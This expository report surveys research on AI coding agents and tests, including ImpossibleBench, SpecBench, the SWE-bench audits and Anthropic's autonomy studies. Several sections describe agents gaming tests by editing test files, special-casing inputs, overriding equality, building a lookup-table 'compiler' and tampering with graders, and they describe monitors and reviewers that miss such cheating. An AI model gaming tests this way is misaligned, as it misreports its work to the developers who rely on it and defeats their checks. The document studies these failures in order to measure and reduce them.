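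Rehan ran this process 24 times, on two versions of four specifications. With the original specifications, 92% of runs succeeded, and the successful ones passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After the requirements changed, 58% of runs succeeded and the average fell to 78%. Most of the failed runs missed only one or two of the visible tests.

An agent that writes tests without seeing the other agent's work can't copy mistakes from it. But both agents may misread an unclear sentence in the specification the same way, especially if they run on the same model, which Rehan allows. Unclear wording can also lead to contradictory tests. If a user asks for the "top customers", one test might require the agent to ask what that means, while another requires it to answer right away. Rehan therefore lets the specification include examples of how to handle such requests.

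When an agent writes tests for existing software by reading the code, circular validation is very likely, because a test that records what the code does will also record its bugs. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, tried to reduce this risk at Google by having an agent write a contract first. For each function, the contract lists what must be true before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. For example, a contract for the rate limit might state that an account with 100 accepted requests in the past 60 seconds gets a refusal. The agent infers these conditions from the function itself, comments, documentation and the way other code uses the function, then writes tests for them.

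They compared this agent with one that wrote tests directly, using the same model and 90 old bugs from Google's production software. With five runs per bug, the tests based on contracts caught 63.2% of the bugs, and the tests written directly caught about 53%. The quality of the contract made a large difference. Tests caught the bug in 54.9% of cases when the contract included the condition that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it didn't.

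However, the agent read code that engineers had already fixed, and the researchers then ran its tests on the old, faulty version. The experiment shows that the tests would often catch the same bug if it came back, but not that an agent reading the faulty code would have found it. That agent might have written the fault into the contract as a guarantee. A developer could catch such an error by reading the contract, which is in ordinary language, but Tufano and colleagues make that step optional and left it out of the experiment.

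People can also review tests that a model has drafted. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, built TDDev, a tool that drafts such tests for web applications from a short description. Each test consists of steps to take in a browser and a result that should appear on the page. For 101 applications, the drafts covered 575 of the 647 human-written requirements (88.9%). Many of the missed requirements involved details that the description didn't mention, such as a confirmation message or the order of a list. The drafts averaged 23.5 tests per application, while the human-written sets averaged 6.4, so the user has a lot to review.

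In a trial, three professional developers each built an application with and without TDDev. Without it, they spent an average of 4.7 minutes of a 15.2-minute session testing the application and telling the agent what to fix. With it, sessions took 18.7 minutes, but the developers did nothing after revising the draft tests. The reported zero minutes of manual work excludes that revision, so TDDev saved them less than 4.7 minutes of work.

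### Whether it helps to tell an agent to work test-first

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, found that putting the test-driven routine in the agent's instructions can backfire. Their TDAD, short for "test-driven agentic development", is a tool that helps coding agents avoid regressions. Rehan's TDAD is a different tool that produces instructions for agents, so results for one don't apply to the other. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, uses Rehan's as an example of how to govern AI-assisted development.

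Alonso and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with an ordinary prompt, with instructions to write tests before code, and with those instructions plus a map of the existing tests a change might affect.

| | Ordinary prompt | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Issues with any patch | 86% | 75% | 74% |
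| Existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

To make the map, the tool reads the project's code without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import each other, and which tests exercise which code. It then scores each test by how likely a change is to affect it:

score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c

Here w depends on how the test is connected to the changed code, and c on how reliable that kind of connection is. A test that exercises the changed code directly has a w of 0.95 and a c of 1, for a score of 0.965. A test that only imports the changed file has a w of 0.5 and a c of 0.45, for a score of 0.485. The tool saves the map as a text file, which the agent searches for the files it has edited. The agent then runs the tests listed for them and fixes whatever it has broken.

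Alonso and colleagues think the instructions did harm because they took up room that the small model needed for the project's code, and led it to attempt bigger changes across more files without knowing which tests to check.

The averages depend heavily on a few very bad patches, though. With the test-first instructions, the agent broke 799 existing tests, 683 of them in four patches. With the ordinary prompt, it broke 562, including 322 in one patch. The map didn't reduce the share of patches that broke something, but it may have prevented some of the worst damage, partly because the agent more often submitted nothing. That would still be useful, but Alonso and colleagues did no significance tests, and 100 issues is a small sample for measuring rare, severe failures. They also warn that larger models, which have more room for instructions, may not have the same problem.

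Yu and colleagues found that a model scored 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points higher on 224 programming puzzles when the prompt asked it to work out some test cases before writing its solution than when the same prompt left out that step. The model didn't run the tests, so the gain came only from thinking about examples. Each puzzle was self-contained, so the model had no existing software to break.

The gains were much larger in the web-application study, where the agents could act on test results. Liang and colleagues had agents build 20 applications. All received the same written tests, but the comparison group could not run them in a browser or make repairs afterwards. For the others, a testing model opened the application in a browser, followed the steps of each test and reported what went wrong, such as a login form without a submit button.

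The researchers organized the loop in three ways: the agent finished one feature before starting the next, built the whole application and then repaired it, or decided for itself when to test. The table gives the share of tests that the finished applications passed, with a partial pass counted as half.

| Building model | Testing model | No loop | One feature at a time | Whole application | Agent decides |
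|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax M3 | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

As with TDFlow, the final grade was based on the same tests that guided the work, so these are scores on known tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the final grading, so agents that had it as their tester may have gained partly by adjusting to the way it tests. That can't explain the gains of 16 to 22 points for MiniMax M3, which tested its own work.

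Qwen3.5 showed no reliable improvement from testing its own work. It often caused a failure, such as by trying to click a button under the wrong name, and then reported it as a fault in the application. In one case, it repeated the same mistake in all five repair rounds allowed. The building agent responded to such reports by changing working code. When it worked on one feature at a time, it gave up on 48.8% of the features, compared with 12.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the tester. Overall scores also improved with Sonnet as the tester, but the gain was statistically significant only when the agent was in charge of testing.

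Qwen3.5's record also shows that enough false alarms can ruin working software. This casts doubt on Liang and colleagues' view that a false alarm is a safe error because it only triggers an unnecessary repair. In their checks on small applications, their testing method caught the fault in all 20 checks of broken applications but also reported faults in 5 of 20 checks of working ones.

The three studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't establish how much test-first work helps in general. But their results are consistent with the benefit coming mainly from running relevant tests and getting reliable results, and much less from telling the agent to follow a routine. In the study by Alonso and colleagues, the routine alone gave the model more to read but didn't identify the relevant existing tests. Yu's agent and the web-application agents could see what failed and try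 again.

Trying again can also make the software worse. When MiniMax M3 built whole applications and then repaired them, 14 of the 20 got worse from one round to the next at least once, often because a change to shared code broke a page that had worked. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the best version from any round instead of the last one, much as TDFlow does when it selects a patch. The developer can do the same by having her agent save a copy of its work after each full test run, so that a bad repair doesn't replace a better earlier version.

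## When passing the tests does not meet the objective

Suppose the agent enforces the rate limit with this function:

```python
recent = {}  # times of each account's accepted requests

def allow(account, now):
    times = [t for t in recent.get(account, []) if now - t < 60]
    allowed = len(times) < 100
    if allowed:
        times.append(now)
    recent[account] = times
    return allowed
```

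The function counts each account's accepted requests from the past 60 seconds, and it passes all three of the developer's tests. But each machine keeps its own `recent` in memory, so with two machines running, Ann could make 200 requests a minute. The tests can't detect this because they use only one machine.

These tests omit a requirement, but a test can also be wrong. If the developer had miscounted and written a test that requires the service to refuse the 100th request, any code that passed would violate her specification. The agent could also exploit the tests by making them pass with a shortcut that violates the specification. For example, it could write code that limits only an account called "ann", which would pass all three tests but leave her real clients with no limit.

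A clean test run looks the same in each of these cases, but the repairs are different. She has to add a missing test, correct a wrong one, or change the conditions the agent works under.

### Requirements the tests leave out

Even the tests of mature open-source projects leave out much of what their maintainers want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest and say whether they would merge each one. Most of the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

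The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

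Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers have good reason to care about these flaws because they will have to read and change the code for years, but tests that only check the program's output can't detect them.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have. METR told them not to penalize patches for lacking new tests, which helped the agents. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models might do better.

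### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified was created because the original SWE-bench had too many faulty tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 that seemed sound went into the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

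In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over implementation details. One problem requires a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't request. One such problem comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed the tests.

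About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimates. METR had its maintainers review patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. But 27 is a small sample, and OpenAI chose problems that models kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be more common.

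Replacing the benchmark may not have solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but according to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

Letting the agent read the tests, as TDFlow does, reduces the harm from a narrow test but increases the harm from a wrong expected result, because the agent may change correct code to match it. In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, report tests that pass only if the output repeats a typo from the original code. They built a model-based judge to remove such tasks from their training data, but it was better at recognizing unclear instructions than tests that didn't match the instructions. They also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. If an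 agent fails the same test all night, the developer should therefore first check whether the test is wrong.

Models can also pass flawed tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework involved.

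### ImpossibleBench

When a test contradicts the specification, an agent has to choose which to follow. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this conflict on purpose in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents exploit tests. They took 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a model alter the tests in two ways.

The one-off version changes one expected result. For example, if the specification implies that f(2) is 4, the altered test requires 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5. The agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. But they were able to edit the test files, and they had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure.

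Code that follows the specification returns 4 and fails. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification or tampering with the tests, so every pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is 0%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

Every pass counts as a violation only if the altered tests contradict the specification. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that the project's real fix failed the altered tests, and removed the alterations it passed. But OpenAI's audit shows that some SWE-bench tests check details that the description never mentions. If the alteration changes one of those details, an agent can pass the altered test without violating the specification. Such cases could inflate the 76% figure. The conflicting version is a better measure because honest code usually can't satisfy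 both tests. In one published example, however, the tests require an error message to match two different words, and a single message could contain both.

The agents cheated in four ways, which would look like this in the rate-limit task:

- Editing the tests: the agent changes `REFUSED` to `OK` in a test its code fails.
- Special-casing: the code recognizes a test's input, such as the account name "ann", and returns the expected answer only for that.
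- Keeping extra state: the code counts how often a test has called it and answers differently the second time.
- Redefining equality: the code returns a reply that Python treats as equal to both `OK` and `REFUSED`, so every comparison succeeds.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods, including the three that work even if an agent obeys an instruction not to modify the tests.

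### What makes agents exploit tests less

Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions, the agents' access to the tests and their options when stuck. The loosest prompt told the agent to implement the function and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. These are GPT-5's cheating rates on tasks with conflicting tests:

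| Tasks | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Loosest prompt to strictest | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser prompt to strict one | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Strict prompt, plus a way to end the run | 54% | 9% |

Better prompt wording almost eliminated cheating on the puzzles but had much less effect on real projects. It also worked less well for o3, which still cheated on 33% of the puzzles under the strictest prompt.

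The strict prompt already told agents to stop when they found a bad test, but the harness kept prompting them to try again after each failure. In the last row of the table, an agent could submit a short message asking for human intervention, which ended the run. This reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. So the developer's instruction to stop and show her any old test that can't pass is useful only if her harness lets the agent stop. A goal mode that starts a new turn whenever a test fails could make that instruction ineffective.

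Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and barely affected honest work. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still special-case the tests or redefine equality. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero. The few remaining passes seemed to come from code that accepted more behavior than the specification called for, so a pass doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. Hiding the tests also reduced the agents' success on the ordinary benchmark, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

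Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The feedback that helps an agent repair its code overnight therefore also gives it more chances to look for a shortcut.

### Shortcuts outside the test files

GPT-5 and the other models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. Wang and colleagues report more recent figures from training a model called Qwen-Turbo. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. If passing the tests earns the reward, training can teach a model to take shortcuts as well as to program.

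An automated review of the model's runs looked for seven kinds of suspicious behavior. Overall, 60.0% of the runs passed the tests.

| Behavior | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
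| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

These percentages don't measure cheating directly. Searching a project's history is a normal way to find out when a bug appeared, and an agent may try odd things because it is already failing. But the two behaviors with above-average success both involve finding somebody else's answer. The researchers had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The risk is lower for a developer with a private project, since nobody has published the fix for her rate limit.

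Wang and colleagues then added a monitor that checked each run's commands and penalized the model for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. They compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The model trained without it passed the tests on about 69% of tasks on average, but this included 29% of all tasks where the monitor flagged a shortcut. The model trained with it passed about 61%, almost all without a flag. Choosing between the two by test results alone would therefore favor the model that cheated more.

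However, the team used the same monitor to train the model and to score it. The model may partly have learned to avoid the patterns on the monitor's list, and a shortcut missing from the list would count as honest work. For this reason, the team kept adding newly discovered patterns to the list during training.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures that visible tests miss when an agent builds a whole program. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. For example, the database task has separate visible tests for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test that does all three in one query. Each task has a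 reference program that passes both the visible and hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = visible-test pass rate − hidden-test pass rate

A program that passes 57 of 60 visible tests (95%) and 54 of 90 hidden tests (60%) has a gap of 35 percentage points.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two. The 90th-percentile gap, which 90% of runs stay below, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation among tasks (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines.

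The clearest exploit came from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search method, AIDE, discarded it because its visible score was lower.

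SpecBench compares AIDE with two other methods for choosing which version of a program to develop further. Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench, also makes AIDE, and three of SpecBench's four authors helped write the paper that introduced AIDE. This conflict of interest doesn't seem to have favored AIDE much. Of the three methods, AIDE had the best hidden-test score with Codex but the largest gap with another agent, OpenCode.

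### Is every gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. They reason that the specification covers everything in the hidden tests, so a faithful program should pass both sets. But faithful programs can have bugs, including integration errors of the kind programmers made long before they had agents. Suppose the developer's agent moves the request count to the shared database. Two machines might both read a count of 99 at the same instant and both accept a request, for a total of 101. Tests of one machine would pass and a test of two might fail, even though the agent never tried to game the tests.

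When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows didn't recognize columns that came from a joined table. They acknowledge that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

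The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, which suggests that the agent could do the work once it had feedback. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that combining the features was often just difficult. Calling this reward hacking makes a limit of capability sound like a problem of motive.

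Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under human supervision and checked it against a large, standard suite of C programs. Claude did not develop it against SpecBench's visible tests, so it couldn't have gamed them. The compiler still passed 97.8% of those tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The suite used in development didn't include such programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but a simpler explanation is that the tests omitted a requirement.

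The gap shows how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. A gap of zero doesn't show that the program is good, since a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero. Finding out why the visible tests overstate quality requires reading the code. Comparing agents with human programmers who work from the same visible tests would help show how much of the gap is specific to agents.

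### Why stronger models do worse on one benchmark and better on the other

More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench but had smaller gaps in SpecBench. These results are compatible because only the SpecBench tasks have honest solutions.

A stronger model can build more of a working database, so it passes more of the hidden tests and its gap shrinks. When two tests contradict each other, no model can pass both honestly, so programming skill only helps it find a way around them, such as an object that equals everything. A weaker model might try just as hard to pass but fail to find a trick that works, and ImpossibleBench would count that failure as good behavior. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, which fits this explanation, since an agent has to understand the code to exploit its tests.

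But cheating doesn't depend on capability alone. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, possibly because of their training. A more capable model is more likely to get the developer's rate limit right if her tests are sound, but if they contradict each other, it may also be better at hiding the contradiction from her.

### Stronger tests and what they cost

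Hidden tests are the simplest addition. The developer could write a few more tests, keep them off the agent's machine and run them in the morning. An agent can't special-case an account name it has never seen. She has to write these tests herself or have a separate agent write them from the specification. If they depend on a detail she never mentioned, such as a function name, they will reject good work, as the pylint tests did. They also become less useful if she reports each failure to the agent and reruns the same tests, because the agent can start fitting its code to them. If she has forgotten that the service runs on three machines, her hidden tests will probably omit this too.

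Mutation testing, the planting of small errors that Yu and colleagues used to grade an agent's tests, can reveal some gaps automatically. If a tool changed the 60 in `allow` to 30, all three of the developer's tests would still pass. They would even pass if the function never discarded old times, in which case an account that made 100 requests would stay blocked forever. This test would catch both faults:

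```python
def test_limit_expires():
    send("ann", 100, at=0)
    assert send("ann", 1, at=59) == [REFUSED]
    assert send("ann", 1, at=60) == [OK]
```

The main drawback is computing time, because each change requires another test run. With 200 changes and a three-minute test suite, that is ten hours. Some changes have no effect on what the program does, and someone has to sort these from the real gaps. The tool can only alter existing code, and the function has no code for sharing a count between machines, so no alteration would reveal the problem.

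With property-based testing, the developer states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates many random inputs to look for a violation. Let A(t) be the number of an account's requests that the service has accepted in the 60 seconds up to time t. The rule for the rate limit is

A(t) ≤ 100 for every account and every time t

The tool might try thousands of request sequences, with timings she would never think of, and an agent can't easily special-case them all. But a service that refuses every request also satisfies this rule, so she needs a second rule, that the service refuses a request only when the account has already had 100 accepted in the past 60 seconds. The tool also has to vary which machine receives each request, or it will test one machine thousands of times and find nothing. Rules like these take more thought than examples, and some objectives, such as a page that visitors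 find easy to use, can't be written as a rule.

A formal proof goes further than tests by showing that the code obeys a rule for every possible input, with a program checking each step of the argument. Wang and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. People can still prove such properties of particular programs.

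Someone could probably prove that `allow` never accepts more than 100 requests per account in any 60 seconds, but even if the proof were correct, two machines running `allow` would still accept 200. A proof about the whole service would have to describe the machines, their shared database and their clocks, and it would hold only if that description was accurate. This specialist work may be worthwhile for code that controls money or medical equipment, but it is hard to justify for a rate limit. An agent could write the proof, since the proof checker would reject a bad one, but the developer would still have to read the rule it proves and decide whether it is the one she wants.

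### Independent review

A human reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote down. METR's maintainers rejected patches for faults that the tests had missed, but they also rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted, so a single reviewer's decision is not very reliable. Careful review also takes time, and agents can produce code faster than people can read it.

A second model can read everything, but it misses a lot. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the records of runs that had cheated, the models identified 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some of the missed cases came with a plausible excuse. In one, the task was to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority.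 The agent wrote code that did this, citing "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

Agents can also learn to exploit a model that grades them. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to build web pages, another model first graded the pages from their code and static screenshots. The trained model learned to raise its grades by writing longer and longer code. A grader that also reviewed recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, avoided the problem. This grader takes more computing, but its grades depend less on how the code and screenshots look.

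Asking the agent to review its own work takes fewer resources, but the results are mixed. In an earlier version of their study, Zhao and colleagues had agents try to speed up code for graphics processors. In 78.5% of the runs, the code became faster in isolation but didn't speed up the real workload. That share fell to 59.1% when the agent had to check for this problem after each apparent improvement. On a set of ten algorithm problems, the same procedure raised the comparable share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

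Any reviewer of the rate limit, human or model, would need to know how the live service runs. A reviewer who knew that it uses three machines would probably stop at `recent = {}`, the first line of the agent's code, and ask where that list of times is stored. Without that knowledge, they would see a short, tidy function that appears to limit each client to 100 requests a minute, as requested.

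## Who decides what in practice

When the agent wrote `recent = {}`, it chose to have each machine keep its own count. The developer would have wanted to make that choice herself, because it determines how many requests a client can send. Anthropic has published two large studies of how people and agents divide such choices in real work, mostly in Claude Code.

### How a model counts decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, no researcher reads the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classifies each session using a fixed set of questions, and the researchers see only totals across many users.

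The classifier lists every meaningful decision in a session and sorts them into two groups. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions are about which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. A success criterion is therefore a planning decision. The classifier then assigns each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives two numbers per session:

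user's planning share = planning decisions by the user / all planning decisions

user's execution share = execution decisions by the user / all execution decisions

Suppose a session on the rate limit contains four planning decisions and five execution decisions. In planning, the developer asks for the limit, defines a client as a user account, and says the work is done when all the older tests pass. The agent decides that refused requests won't count toward the limit. In execution, the developer names the test command, and the agent chooses the files, the function names, how to store the counts and the wording of the error. She therefore makes 75% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, close to the study's averages of about 70% and 20%.

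The shares give every decision equal weight, so an agent that makes a quarter of the planning decisions may have made the most important one. The classifier can also list only decisions that leave a trace in the transcript. If it recorded `recent = {}` at all, it would probably count it as a choice of code, even though that line raises the limit from 100 requests to 300. The averages also cover other work besides programming. Only 56% of the sessions consisted mainly of writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents, while the rest included planning, running software, analyzing data and writing documents.

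A typical session had about four turns. Claude took an average of about ten actions per user message, such as reading a file or running a command. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about 8 actions per turn, and when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Handing over the planning may lead to longer turns, but longer turns could also lead Claude to make more of the planning decisions, since a long job raises more questions that someone has to settle.

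### What expertise changes

People who know their subject get more work out of each message. The classifier rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is still an expert at the task because they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the month-end close.

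A typical message from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. Among sessions with similar work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output. The unadjusted ratios are 2.4 and 5.3.

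Experts also succeeded more often. A session counts as a verified success if the classifier judges that the user achieved their goal and finds hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices had verified successes in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A programming job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for people in other occupations.

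These results make sense if experts do better mostly because they include details that the request would otherwise leave out. A developer who knows that her service runs on three machines can say so in her first message. But the classifier judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went smoothly. Passing tests also count as hard evidence, so a rate limit that passes its tests but fails on three machines can still be counted as a "verified" success.

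### How long agents work between messages

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

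It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. People returning from the winter holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That inference is shaky, because people may adopt a new model gradually or take a while to trust it with longer jobs. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some further evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models would also produce both changes.

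Turn length is also a poor measure of how much an agent decides. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and a slow test suite can add ten minutes in which the agent decides nothing. Subtracting these turn lengths from METR's time horizon doesn't measure the overhang either, because the time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person.

### Approving less and interrupting more

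Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Approving less and interrupting more are compatible trends because approvals and interruptions are alternative ways to stop a mistake. A developer who interrupts more doesn't necessarily trust the agent less. Suppose the agent starts to rewrite the login code because it needs a way to tell clients apart. A developer who must approve each edit can refuse the first one, so she has no reason to interrupt. If she has turned approvals off, the agent makes the edit right away, and she has to notice it, stop the agent and explain that every client already has an account number.

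Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is probably true of the turns they interrupted. The other 91% are harder to interpret, because the record looks the same whether a user watched the whole turn and was satisfied or didn't watch it at all. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

Giving up approvals may reduce safety less than it seems to, since people who see too many prompts stop reading them. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings, so part of the rise to 40% may come from people discovering that they could turn approvals off. Both figures also reflect habits formed before auto mode became the default.

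The same study looked at software that other companies build on Anthropic's models, using data on single actions because whole sessions weren't visible. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People supervise complex tasks less closely because approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of steps.

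Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, but the argument is reasonable when a developer is at her desk. She can't intervene while she is asleep, so an overnight run depends on limits she set beforehand and on the agent stopping by itself.

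### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons in 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
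|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get a password or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
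| To get approval for an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

The agent most often stopped to let the user make a planning decision. Users interrupted far more often because the agent lacked information they had than because they had changed their minds, which was rare.

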